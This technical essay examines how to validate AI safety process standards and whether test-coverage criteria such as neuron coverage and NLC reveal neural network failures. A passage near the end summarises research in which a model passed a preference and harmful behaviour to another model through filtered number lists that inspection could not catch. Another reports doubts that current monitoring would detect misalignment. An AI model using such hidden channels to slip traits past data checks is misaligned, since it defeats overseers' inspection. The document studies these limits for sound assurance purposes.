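Researchers can study the text of the standard, the standard as developers apply it, or a recipe, meaning a particular combination of techniques that satisfies the standard. The text is the easiest to study because it is public and one person can review it, but it may be vague, and developers may interpret it in ways its writers did not expect. Studying the standard as developers apply it accounts for those differences, but companies may refuse to share their records, and the results may be out of date by the time researchers have collected enough of them. For the coding assistant, a recipe might be a specific filter followed by a human check of 1,000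 random examples. Results for a recipe apply wherever developers use it, but they leave out any other effect of certification, such as engineers working more carefully because they expect an outside audit.

**Choose a strategy, then a research method.** The table applies the options from the workshop to the coding assistant.

| Option | What the researchers would do | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
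| Strategy: measure the overall effect | Compare data losses at developers who follow the standard and developers who do not | Losses may be too rare to compare, and the developers may differ in other ways |
| Strategy: assess each part | Test each required filter separately | The parts may work differently in combination |
| Strategy: test necessary conditions | Check whether two auditors give the same developer the same score | It can expose a bad standard but cannot show that a standard works |
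| Strategy: look at past problems | See whether a known kind of failure becomes rarer after the standard adds a rule against it | It can miss new failures, including any that the rule causes |
| Method: historical study | Use existing incident reports | Developers record incidents differently and may not share them |
| Method: survey | Ask auditors and engineers | It measures what people think, which may be wrong |
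| Method: experiment with people | Ask volunteers to find errors planted in a dataset | Professionals are hard to recruit, and the task has to be small |

In *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, a paper from the workshop, McDermid (2014) considers it infeasible to link standards directly to accidents. The standard's contribution is very hard to isolate because software also depends on the engineers' skill, their managers and their tools. McDermid suggests testing a necessary condition, that stricter levels of a standard should remove more uncertainty than lenient ones. Experts could first review this on paper, and researchers could then decide whether experiments with students or company data would be worthwhile.

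AI developers can also train a model twice, once with a filter and once without, changing nothing else. This experiment would be very difficult with conventional software, because a team of engineers cannot write the same program twice without remembering the first attempt. Training a large model twice is expensive, but the comparison rules out most other explanations for a difference between the two models.

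### The number of systems and tests

Validation needs enough systems to separate a real relationship from chance. If the true correlation between compliance and failures is *r*, a study has an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level when the number of systems is about:

*n* = (2.80 / *z*)² + 3, where *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 takes about 85 systems, and detecting one of 0.5 takes 29.

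SaferAI scored the frameworks of only 12 companies. A study of that size would have a good chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.73 or higher. It would detect a true correlation of 0.3 about 15% of the time. The narrow range of scores, from 8% to 34%, would probably make the relationship even harder to detect.

Detecting a correlation is also much easier than showing that it is strong. A study that observed a correlation of 0.9 would need about 86 systems for the lower end of its 95% interval to reach the German threshold of 0.85.

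These numbers assume that somebody already knows each system's failure rate. To tell two failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ apart with the same 80% chance, the number of tests in each group has to be about:

*n* = 7.84 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For rates of 1 and 2 in 10,000, this gives about 235,000 tests per group. The groups would have about 24 and 47 failures, just enough that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. At $168 per test, the 470,000 tests would cost $79 million. The best case in the earlier calculation saved 22,484 tests per system, so this comparison would use about as many tests as 21 such systems would save.

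The researchers also have to spread those tests over many systems. If they ran 235,000 tests on one compliant system and 235,000 on one noncompliant system, they would learn very little about compliance, because the results could reflect other differences between the two systems.

A study has to trade off the number of systems it tests against the number of tests it runs on each. Suppose systems' failure rates average 1 in 10,000, with a standard deviation of the same size. Running 30,000 tests on a system would produce three failures on average, and luck would often move the count by one or two. This noise weakens a true correlation of 0.3 to about 0.26, so the study needs roughly 114 systems instead of the 85 it would need without noise, and the tests cost $575 million. With 3,000 tests per system, the correlation weakens to 0.14 and the study needs 376 systems, but the total cost falls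 to $190 million. The cheaper plan is hard to carry out because there may not be 376 comparable systems.

Validating a process measure takes far fewer tests when failures are common. Distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 100 from one of 2 in 100 takes only about 2,300 tests per group. But using a measure validated on minor failures, such as a coding assistant editing the wrong file, to predict serious ones makes the minor failures a second surrogate, which also needs validating.

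### Safety management in chemical plants

Chemical companies face this problem with injuries and explosions. Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and Elliott (2006), in *Predicting and Confirming the Effectiveness of Systems*, calculate that an average American plant covered by the government's accident-prevention rules had about three recordable injuries a year but a reportable chemical accident only about once in 40 years. A plant can therefore use its own records to find out whether a new management system reduces injuries, but not whether it prevents explosions.

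A survey of how employees saw safety predicted injuries well across 12 sites. Sites with higher scores had fewer injuries, and the correlation between scores and three-year injury rates was 0.87 in size. But with only 12 sites, the 95% interval runs from about 0.59 to 0.96, so the result would not meet the German threshold. All the sites also belonged to the same company.

A low injury rate may be a poor measure of explosion risk. Esso's gas plant at Longford in Australia had an excellent injury record before explosions and fires killed two people in 1998. Most injuries come from slips and falls, which take only one mistake, while a major chemical accident usually requires several safety barriers to fail. However, Rosenthal and colleagues note that many practitioners believed the two risks were unrelated but had no data to support this.

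Studies of more serious events did not find consistent correlations. In a two-year study of offshore oil and gas installations, those with better survey scores for communication had fewer employees who had accidents in the first year, but no survey score was associated with fewer in the second. Installations with better scores for management commitment had more dangerous occurrences in the second year, possibly because committed managers report more of them. A study of six chemical sites could not establish a robust correlation from accident data alone.

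In 1992 the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, introduced a standard for managing the risks of chemical processes and projected that risk would fall by 80% in years six to ten. An analysis of US accidents between 1995 and 1999 found no significant trend. Plants reported almost 400 accidents a year, enough to reveal a fall close to that size, but the data ended early in the forecast period. European accident records showed no significant fall either.

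Rosenthal and colleagues still believe that good management prevents accidents, and suggest that many companies had adopted the rules without managing safety effectively. That may be true, but they also say that neither the American nor the European rules gave anyone a way to tell in advance whether a management system was effective. Without a way to tell, a supporter of the rules can explain any accident by saying that the plant's management must have been ineffective.

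European regulators had based their rules partly on a finding that management failures contributed to over 85% of reported accidents. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many plants with no accidents had similar failures. Investigators look for management problems after an explosion but rarely look as hard at a plant where nothing has gone wrong.

Rosenthal and colleagues propose a case-control study to fix this. Researchers would compare safety management at 100 plants that had an accident and 100 similar plants that did not. If 50% of the accident-free plants followed some practice and only 30% of the plants that had an accident did, the study would have about an 84% chance of detecting the difference. It would be far cheaper than waiting for accidents at 200 random plants, which would have only about five a year in total.

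The same design may be the cheapest way to validate a process measure for AI because it needs no new tests. Researchers could compare systems that caused a serious incident with similar systems that did not. They would have to use records from before the incident, since developers often improve their process afterwards. The comparison would show which practices are associated with lower risk, but not the failure rate, so an assessor would still need direct tests to establish how low the risk is.

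### Aviation and computer security

Supporters of process standards most often point to aviation. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014), which discusses the predecessor of DO-178C, reports that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that nobody had attributed the loss of an aircraft carrying passengers to a software failure. Daniels found this comforting but surprising, because no public data showed how many defects the standard prevents or which of its requirements matter. Companies that want to save money could therefore drop a requirement that turns out to be essential.

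The good record needs some qualification. Daniels wrote before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, in which software acted on false readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. That software largely did what its requirements specified. DO-178B is meant to check that software meets its requirements, not that the requirements are safe. Daniels had already noticed this pattern in earlier incidents. Pilots also deserve some of the credit for the record. For example, when a faulty unit upset a Boeing 777 in flight, the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally.

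There is little evidence on the standard's own levels, but Daniels cites an analysis of software for a military transport aircraft, which found no significant difference in the rate of anomalies between level A, the strictest, and level B. The standard therefore seems to fail McDermid's test, although an anomaly in the code is not necessarily a dangerous fault. Daniels suggests an experiment in which one team checks an existing open-source program to level D, while another checks it to level C and then does the extra work for levels B and A. Counting the defects found at each stage would show what the stricter levels add. With only two teams, however, some of the difference between levels D and C could come from differences between the teams.

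In February 2025, a member of a system safety mailing list asked what evidence there was that following a process leads to reliable code. *Comparing reliability predictions with reality* (Schaefer, 2025) quotes the reply from Peter Ladkin, a system safety specialist. Ladkin pointed to the operating histories of modern aircraft and to the British company Praxis, which regularly estimated the reliability of the software it delivered. Praxis had also tried to write a bug-free access control system, Tokeneer, of about 10,000 lines. Ladkin recalled that only two bugs were found later.

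Tokeneer is good evidence that careful engineers can write a small program with very few faults. It is weaker evidence for process compliance, because Praxis used methods that establish facts about the code itself, and nobody has such methods for a large neural network. Schaefer, who spent 26 years in the defence industry, objected that processes for small projects do not scale to large ones. Large projects lose information when engineers move on, and money meant for testing gets spent on earlier stages that overrun.

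Neither the aircraft case nor the Praxis case includes a comparison with similar developers who did not follow the process. Several people at the NASA workshop thought that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without their standards. Suppose careful developers build systems that fail on 1 in 10,000 uses and careless ones build systems that fail on 4 in 10,000, whether or not they comply. Suppose also that there are equal numbers of each, and that 80% of the careful developers comply but only 20% of the careless ones do. Compliant systems will then fail on 1.6 in 10,000 uses and the others on 3.4, so compliance will appear to halve the risk even though it has no effect.

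An assessor could still use compliance to predict risk in this example, because it identifies careful developers. By Goodhart's law, compliance would stop predicting risk once careless developers started to comply too. Evidence that compliance reduces risk is therefore more valuable than evidence of a correlation, particularly if regulators plan to reward compliance.

Security has a similar standard, the Common Criteria, which governments and companies use to judge whether a product is secure enough. Graydon and Holloway report criticism that it seems to have had little effect on measures such as the number of known vulnerabilities. That number is an imperfect measure, because people find more vulnerabilities in products they examine more closely. In *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards* (2013), Graydon and Kelly instead wrote out the argument that leads from the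 standard's requirements to the conclusion that a product is secure, and looked for gaps in it. They found 121 problems, from vague wording to missing evidence that would have substantially increased confidence. These problems show that a certificate is a weak basis for claiming that a product is secure, but they don't show how secure the certified products are.

Many standards have these problems. Fenton and Neil (1998), in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, came across more than 250 software engineering standards and found no evidence that any was effective by the paper's criteria. They were more worried that most were written in a way that made it impossible to tell whether they were effective. An AI standard could avoid this by stating which failures it should reduce and by how much.

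### Evidence from AI systems

When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3.1 Pro model in October 2026, it compared results with and without one process measure. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model had become good at hacking without anyone training it for that purpose. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to release, but kept the general coding tasks.

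Moonshot then gave both versions the source code of programs such as the Linux kernel, with a hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and asked them to take control of the program. The version trained on the security material succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version succeeded on 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

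The comparison shows that the filter reduced hacking ability only slightly. The rest of the new training would have raised the score by 57 points, and the filter reduced that gain by fewer than ten. The unfiltered version was essential because anyone who compared only the two released models would have seen the score rise from 33.3% to 81% in the release that used the filter, and might have concluded that the filter made hacking easier.

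Because success was common, telling 90.5% from 81% takes only about 210 tasks per version, compared with the 235,000 tests for rates of 1 and 2 in 10,000. However, the experiment covers one filter at one company, and it measures hacking ability, not how often people use the model to cause harm. Showing that filtering predicts lower risk in general would take similar comparisons from many developers. Maier suggests asking other developers to report them.

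Filtering also has limits when the dangerous material can't be seen. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a language model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that broke the required format, then trained a second copy of the original model on the numbers. The second model chose owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The researchers also passed on harmful behaviour this way, even after removing numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

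An assessor who read a random sample of those numbers would have found nothing wrong. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different starting models, so it does not undermine every data filter. But it does mean that the records should identify which model generated each batch of data, and that inspecting the data cannot replace testing the finished model.

Most process measures for AI have never been compared with how often the systems fail. Neither SaferAI nor the Carnegie Mellon team made this comparison for its scores. An assessor should treat an AI process score as unvalidated unless the developer can produce such a comparison. Most of these scores would be at level 3 in the medical ranking, because little besides a plausible mechanism supports them.

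Low risk would not prove that the process worked, either. In October 2026 the independent evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right. But it thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had succeeded. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

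If METR is right, a study of current models could find that developers with extensive safety processes have had no catastrophes, but only because no model could have caused one. The apparent link between process and safety could then disappear as models become more capable. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing models of similar ability and repeating the comparison with each new generation.

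## Measuring test coverage in programs and in neural networks

An assessor without a validated process measure can still ask how much of the system the developer's tests exercised. A coverage criterion lists what the tests must exercise, so the assessor can report the share they did exercise. This list comes from the code for an ordinary program, but researchers have had to decide what to include for a neural network.

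### Coverage of one decision in a program

Suppose a train's software must open the doors if the train is stationary (A) and either the driver has pressed the button (B) or a passenger has pulled the emergency handle (C). The code contains one decision, "A and (B or C)", made up of three conditions. Each condition can be true or false, so there are eight combinations.

Statement coverage is the share of the program's instructions that the tests have run. A single test, in which the train is stationary and the driver presses the button, runs the instruction that opens the doors. This brings statement coverage to 100%, even though the test does not check that the doors ever stay shut.

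Branch coverage requires tests of both outcomes of the decision. The tester could add a test in which the driver presses the button while the train is moving. But neither test involves the handle, so if the programmer forgot about it and wrote "A and B", the program would still pass both tests with full branch coverage.

MC/DC, or modified condition/decision coverage, requires the tests to show that each condition can change the result on its own. For every condition, there must be two tests that differ only in that condition and have different results. Four of the eight combinations are enough:

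| Test | A: train stationary | B: button pressed | C: handle pulled | Doors should open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | No |

Tests 1 and 4 show the effect of A, tests 1 and 2 the effect of B, and tests 2 and 3 the effect of C. The tester needs the first three tests, because B matters only when the train is stationary and nobody has pulled the handle, and C matters only when the train is stationary and the driver has not pressed the button. But the tester could replace test 4 with one in which the train is moving, a passenger has pulled the handle and the driver has not pressed the button, since that differs from test 3 only in A.

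With *n* independent conditions, MC/DC takes as few as *n* + 1 tests, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. For 20 conditions, that is 21 tests instead of about a million.

Even in this small example, running only four tests can miss a mistake. Suppose the programmer puts the brackets in the wrong place and writes "(A and B) or C", so that pulling the handle opens the doors of a moving train. All four tests in the table still pass, and they also satisfy MC/DC for the faulty code, but the alternative to test 4 would have exposed the mistake.

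### What coverage reveals in a program

Ashmore and Banks (2021), in *The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures*, explain that safety engineers write tests from the requirements, run them, and then measure coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercised. Suppose every test passes, but none runs a branch that opens the doors when someone inserts a maintenance key. This gap may mean that the requirements left out the maintenance key, that the code does something nobody asked for, or that the tester forgot to test an existing requirement.

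Low coverage therefore gives the engineers something specific to investigate. Full coverage is less informative, because tests can run every line of code and still miss a requirement that is absent from both the documents and the code, such as what should happen when the speed sensor sticks at zero.

An assessor who hopes to run fewer tests also needs to know whether sets of tests with higher coverage find more faults, and the evidence on this is disputed. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, built 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs, planted small artificial faults in the programs, and counted how many each set detected. Larger sets tended to have more coverage and to detect more faults. Among sets with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and detection was only low to moderate, and stricter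 coverage criteria predicted detection no better than simple ones. They concluded that coverage helps identify under-tested code but is a poor target.

Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014) were more positive in *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers*, finding that statement coverage predicted the detection of artificial faults fairly well across hundreds of Java programs. Chen and colleagues (2020), including Holmes, then argued in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* that experimenters should not hold the number of tests fixed, partly because this produces unrepresentative sets of tests. The objection seems reasonable to the extent that testers usually raise coverage by writing more tests, so a comparison at a fixed size leaves out much of what they do.

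An assessor could not use either side's result to convert coverage into a failure rate, because the studies only counted how many planted faults the tests detected.

### Criteria based on neurons

Since a single input can bring a neural network's line coverage to 100%, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed neuron coverage instead. It counts a neuron as covered if its activation exceeds a threshold *t* on at least one test:

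neuron coverage = (neurons with activation above *t* on at least one test) / (all neurons)

Activations in different layers can have very different sizes, so Pei and colleagues rescaled each layer's activations to run from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.75, ten random inputs covered at most 33% of the neurons in any of 15 networks, and only 0.3% in the largest. They took this as evidence that neuron coverage measures thoroughness better than line coverage. These low scores do leave room for improvement, but a score can be hard to raise and still be unrelated to failures.

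They motivated the measure with a network that distinguishes faces from cars, in which one neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red. Random tests will rarely include a clown with a red nose, so they could easily miss a mistake on such pictures. However, tests chosen for neuron coverage could miss it too, because a picture of an ordinary face and one of a red car would cover both neurons.

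Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, wanted to account for how strongly each neuron responds. They first run the training data through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest activation. For *k*-multisection coverage, they divide that range into *k* equal sections:

*k*-multisection coverage = (sections reached by at least one test) / (*k* × number of neurons)

Each test reaches at most one section per neuron, so the score depends heavily on the number of tests. Ma and colleagues ran 5,000 photographs with 10,000 sections per neuron (*k* = 10,000), so the highest possible score was 50%. The two networks scored 13.5% and 22.8%.

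Boundary coverage measures whether tests produce activations outside the range seen in training. Each neuron has two such regions, one below its lowest training activation and one above its highest, and the score is the share of these regions that the tests reach. Tests that resemble the training data will rarely reach them, so the random samples used in direct testing could score close to zero.

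Top-*k* coverage is the share of neurons that are among the *k* most active in their layer on at least one test. Ma and colleagues also counted the different combinations of top neurons across all the layers. The 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 combinations in each network, even when *k* was 1, so the count reflected little besides the number of photographs.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, adapted MC/DC. They treat a neuron as a decision and each neuron in the layer before it as one of its conditions. A pair of tests covers a pair of neurons if the earlier neuron changes between the tests and the later one changes too. There are four versions:

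- **Sign-sign:** the earlier neuron switches on or off, no other neuron in its layer switches, and the later neuron switches.
- **Value-sign:** the earlier neuron's value changes significantly, nothing in its layer switches, and the later neuron switches.
- **Sign-value:** the earlier neuron switches alone, and the later neuron changes significantly without switching.
- **Value-value:** both neurons change significantly, but the later neuron and everything in the earlier layer stay on or off as before.

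The tester has to decide how large a change counts as significant. Sun and colleagues required the later neuron's value to at least double for sign-value coverage and to grow at least fivefold for value-value coverage, and they acknowledge that these thresholds were experimental. The number of pairs also grows quickly with layer size. Two adjacent layers with 1,000 neurons each form a million pairs.

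These criteria can give very different scores for the same tests. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) applied them to LeNet-1 and LeNet-5, which read handwritten digits, and to ResNet20, which sorts small colour photographs into ten classes. The tests were standard sets of 10,000 images.

| Criterion | LeNet-1 | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 |
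| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | 31% | 74% | 99% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 24% | 67% | 14% |
| 10-multisection coverage | 95% | 91% | 99% |
| 1,000-multisection coverage | 60% | 59% | 71% |
| Boundary coverage | 0.9% | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| Sign-sign coverage | 6% | 11% | 25% |
| Value-value coverage | 100% | 15% | 99.6% |

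A developer could truthfully report coverage anywhere from 0.9% to 100% for LeNet-1. The threshold alone can determine which network looks better tested. ResNet20 has higher neuron coverage than LeNet-5 at a threshold of 0.5, but much lower coverage at 0.75.

Usman and colleagues note that, unlike in a conventional program, every test exercises almost every neuron. Neuron coverage with a low threshold would probably be even less informative for a language model, because the model runs its network once for each word or part of a word it writes. One long reply therefore gives each neuron hundreds of chances to pass the threshold.

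### A three-neuron network that fails with full coverage

A very small network shows how full coverage can coexist with an obvious failure. It takes one number, *x*, and has three hidden neurons, each of which turns negative totals into zero:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x* − 0.49)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x* − 0.50)

*h*₃ = max(0, *x* − 0.51)

output = 100(*h*₁ − 2*h*₂ + *h*₃)

The network is required to always output 0. A tester tries *x* = 0.9. The activations are 0.41, 0.40 and 0.39, so the output is 100(0.41 − 0.80 + 0.39) = 0. The test passes, and because all three neurons are active, neuron coverage with a threshold of 0 is 100%.

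At *x* = 0.5, the activations are 0.01, 0 and 0, and the output is 1. The input activates only one neuron, which the tester has already covered, but the network still fails. Its output is wrong for every *x* between 0.49 and 0.51.

If all values of *x* between 0 and 1 are equally common in use, the failure rate is 2%. By the zero-failure formula, 149 random tests would have a 95% chance of exposing the failure. Neuron coverage reaches its maximum after one test, and would even if the failure were much rarer. Moving the outer two thresholds to within a millionth of 0.5 and changing the 100 to a million makes the network fail on only 2 inputs in a million, but the test at 0.9 still passes with full coverage.

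The next table shows how the other criteria perform on the original network, assuming the training inputs ranged from 0 to 1. For sign-sign coverage, the table uses the three pairs that link a hidden neuron to the output and counts the output as on when it is above zero.

| Criterion | Tests that reach the highest possible score | Score | Do the tests expose the failure? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
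| Line coverage | 0.9 | 100% | No |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 0.9 | 100% | No |
| 10-multisection coverage | 0.1, then 0.575 to 0.975 in steps of 0.05 | 100% | No |
| Boundary coverage | 1.1 | 50% | No |
| Top-1 coverage | 0.9 | 33% | No |
| Sign-sign coverage | 0.4, 0.495, 0.505 and 0.9 | 67% | Yes |

Boundary coverage stops at 50% because activations can't fall below zero, and top-1 coverage stops at 33% because *h*₁ is the largest whenever any neuron is active. An assessor who saw either score might ask for more tests, even though no test could raise it.

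Sign-sign coverage does better because it measures how neurons change relative to one another. The hidden neurons switch one at a time only if a test falls between 0.49 and 0.51, where the network fails. Multisection coverage would also expose this failure with 1,000 sections instead of ten, because some sections would lie entirely inside the failing range. But a narrow enough failing range would still fit inside a section that a passing test had already covered.

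### Why full coverage does not rule out failures

In the train software, the branch for the emergency handle exists because of a requirement about the handle. No requirement mentions *h*₂, which exists because it was useful for producing the output in combination with the other two neurons, and on its own it is neither right nor wrong. Ashmore and Banks list four things that make coverage work in conventional software: complete requirements, a way to break them down into small pieces, a close link between the code's structure and its behaviour, and an efficient way to measure coverage. They conclude that none of these applies to neural networks. Even measuring coverage can be difficult, because hardware that runs networks quickly may not make individual activations available.

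Pei and colleagues thought that neurons correspond roughly to separate rules, since each tends to detect a different feature. As evidence, they compared pairs of digit images in a network with 268 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared about 74 of their 84 active neurons on average, while images of different digits shared about 46. Activations therefore carry information about the digit, but more than half of the neurons active for an 8 may already count as covered after a test with a 4.

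The three-neuron network fails because *h*₁ is active while *h*₃ is not, a combination that neuron coverage does not require tests to produce. Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, found that two inputs reached 100% neuron coverage on LeNet-1 but left many failures undetected. They proposed taking groups of three neurons, two in one layer and one in the next, and checking whether the tests produce every on/off combination for each pair in the group. Ten random inputs scored 8.9% on this measure and 30.5% on neuron coverage.

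Their criterion would catch the failure at 0.5, but another failure might depend on four neurons, or on forty. LeNet-5 has only 268 neurons but 651,720 groups of three. Some combinations are also impossible, such as *h*₃ being active while *h*₁ is inactive. In a large network, it can be very hard to tell whether a missing combination is impossible or the tester just hasn't found the right input.

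The size of each activation matters too. When all three neurons are active, the output is correct only because the terms cancel exactly. If training had produced a weight of −2.01 instead of −2 for *h*₂, the output would be −0.02 at *x* = 0.52 and −0.4 at *x* = 0.9, with the same neurons active both times. A tester who allows errors of up to 0.1 would pass the network on the first input and fail it on the second.

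A fixed threshold does not solve this, because the scale of the activations is partly arbitrary. If all three activations are multiplied by 10 and the 100 in the output formula is changed to 10, the output stays the same for every *x*. But with a threshold of 0.75 and no rescaling, the test at 0.9 covers none of the neurons in the original network and all of them in the new one.

Covering every on/off pattern would be far more informative. In a network like this one, the output follows a straight line as long as the pattern stays the same, so a few well-chosen tests of each pattern would show how the network behaves. The three-neuron network has eight combinations of on and off, but only four can occur. LeNet-1 has 52 neurons and up to 4.5 quadrillion patterns, and 268 neurons allow about 5 × 10⁸⁰. Sun and colleagues call this coverage computationally intractable and offer their own criteria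 as a compromise, which testers can satisfy only because the criteria leave most combinations untested.

### NLC and the order of the tests

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, rejected the idea that each neuron is a separate unit. They point out that neurons in a layer process an input jointly, and that a neuron below the threshold can still affect the prediction. Their alternative, Neural Coverage or NLC, which they presented at a software engineering conference in 2023, measures how widely a whole layer's activations vary across the tests. For a network whose layers each have *m* neurons (*m* can differ between layers), the score is:

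NLC = sum over layers of (1/*m*²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(*n*ᵢ, *n*ⱼ)|

Here cov(*n*ᵢ, *n*ⱼ) is the covariance of two neurons' activations. It is positive if the activations tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, the average squared distance of its activation from the mean.

Yuan and colleagues designed NLC to meet eight requirements. Four concern how well it describes the continuous values of the activations, their correlations, and the shape and density of their distribution. The other four are practical. A criterion should be able to use the training data, run efficiently on modern hardware, need little computation to update as new tests arrive, and have no settings for the user to choose. The eight do not include a requirement that adding a test never lower the score.

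Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that adding tests can lower coverage when it is measured by the variance of neuron activations. Suppose two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, so the mean is 0 and the variance is 100. If two more tests give +5 and −5, the variance drops to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4, or 62.5, and measured coverage falls with it.

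This violates monotonicity, the rule that a set of tests must score at least as high as any smaller set it contains. Without monotonicity, a developer could improve the score by deleting tests, possibly including the one that failed. In the three-neuron network, the tests *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 both pass and give *h*₁ a variance of 0.065. Adding the failing test at 0.5 lowers that variance to 0.057. The total score would still rise, because NLC includes the output layer and an output of 1 is unusual there. A wrong output that resembled ordinary ones would not raise the score in the same way.

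Yuan and colleagues noticed the problem and dealt with it by updating the score only when it increases. The result then depends on the order of the tests. If the pair +5 and −5 comes first, the score is 25, and adding +10 and −10 raises it to 62.5. If +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100, and the method ignores the other pair. Two assessors with the same four tests could therefore report different scores, and a developer could try several orders and publish the highest score.

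Kim and colleagues measured the effect by shuffling standard test sets 20 times. The lowest score was up to 4.22% below the highest for the small photographs in CIFAR-10, and up to 10.42% below for the larger and more varied ImageNet photographs. Despite these differences, NLC could still distinguish very different test sets, but an assessor could not rely on it to choose between similar ones.

NLC also has no upper bound, so a score of 80 does not show how much testing is left, whereas statement coverage of 80% means that a fifth of the instructions have not been run. Yuan and colleagues advise developers to make the score as high as they can, which gives no rule for stopping. The score depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying the three hidden activations by 10, as above, multiplies the hidden layer's score by 100 without changing any output.

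Adding up the layers also lets one layer dominate the total. In ResNet50, an ImageNet network, the last layer contributed over 89% of the score. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting each layer separately, and suggest replacing the sum of covariances with the determinant, which reflects the volume the activations spread over. The determinant distinguishes some patterns of correlation that the sum does not, but it takes longer to compute, and they acknowledge that it would leave the main problems unsolved. It would also be zero if the activations of two neurons in a layer were perfectly correlated, however much the others varied.

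Researchers also disagree about how to judge a criterion. Yuan and colleagues checked whether each criterion ranked sets of tests in an order they considered correct. For example, they expected 10,000 different photographs to score higher than thousands of noisy copies of 100 photographs. Kim and colleagues reply that coverage and diversity differ, and that noisy copies may be diverse inputs for a network even if they look identical to a person. This is a fair objection to treating the order as ground truth, but a criterion that scored the noisy copies higher would still need other evidence in its favour.

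Kim and colleagues accept that NLC could help a program generate new tests, which requires only a direction to search in. Ashmore and Banks suggest other uses for neural coverage, such as comparing training data with independent test data, or watching for unusual activations while a system is running. None of these uses requires an assessor to decide that testing is complete. Most work in the field has a similar aim. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, reviewed 89 papers on using coverage to analyse, generate or select tests, and listed the relationship between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

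## What experiments found about neural coverage and failures

Researchers usually check whether test sets with higher coverage expose more of a neural network's failures by building many test sets for one trained network, then measuring the coverage of each and the number of errors it exposes.

### What makes a fair comparison

As with the Java programs, larger test sets tend to have higher coverage and to contain more errors, so size alone can produce a relationship between the two. In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) ran ResNet-20 on 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10 and measured multisection coverage of 58.5%. Coverage rose to 63.8% when they added 5,000 adversarial photographs, which an algorithm had altered slightly to make the network go wrong, and to 64.5% when they added 5,000 ordinary photographs instead. The increase from the adversarial photographs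 is therefore not evidence that coverage responds to errors.

The usefulness of a result also depends on the kind of input. Adversarial inputs are convenient for researchers because they produce many errors, but ordinary users rarely send them. A coverage criterion that responds to them may be responding to the alteration, whether or not the network gets the answer wrong. Assessors need results from natural inputs to learn the failure rate in ordinary use, and results from adversarial inputs if they are worried about attackers.

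Researchers also disagree about how to count errors. If a network mistakes 50 white cats on snow for rabbits, the tests may have found one problem 50 times. A developer who wants to repair the network would rather find 50 different problems. But an assessor estimating a failure rate has to count every wrong answer, because users experience each one.

As with ordinary programs, even a perfect correlation would not let an assessor convert a coverage score into a failure rate.

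### DeepXplore and its first critics

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* and used it to generate tests. Their program altered an input until several networks built for the same task gave different answers, while also trying to activate neurons that had not yet been activated. It found thousands of wrong answers in networks trained on five datasets, which included photographs, road scenes and malware. Finding each one took about a second on a laptop, on average. Retraining the networks on these inputs raised their accuracy by up to 3%.

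These results show that the method is good at finding errors, but they are weaker evidence for coverage. The program searched for disagreements as well as new neurons, and the disagreements alone could explain its success. Ma and colleagues defended their DeepGauge criteria by showing that coverage rose when they added as many adversarial inputs as there were natural ones, but the ResNet-20 example shows why that is not enough.

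Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) raised the first objection in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. In experiments on two datasets, they found adversarial inputs spread throughout the regions that coverage criteria divide a network's behaviour into. A tester can therefore cover a region with an input the network handles correctly and still miss an adversarial input in the same region. They concluded that the search for adversarial inputs had probably exposed the errors that earlier researchers credited to high coverage.

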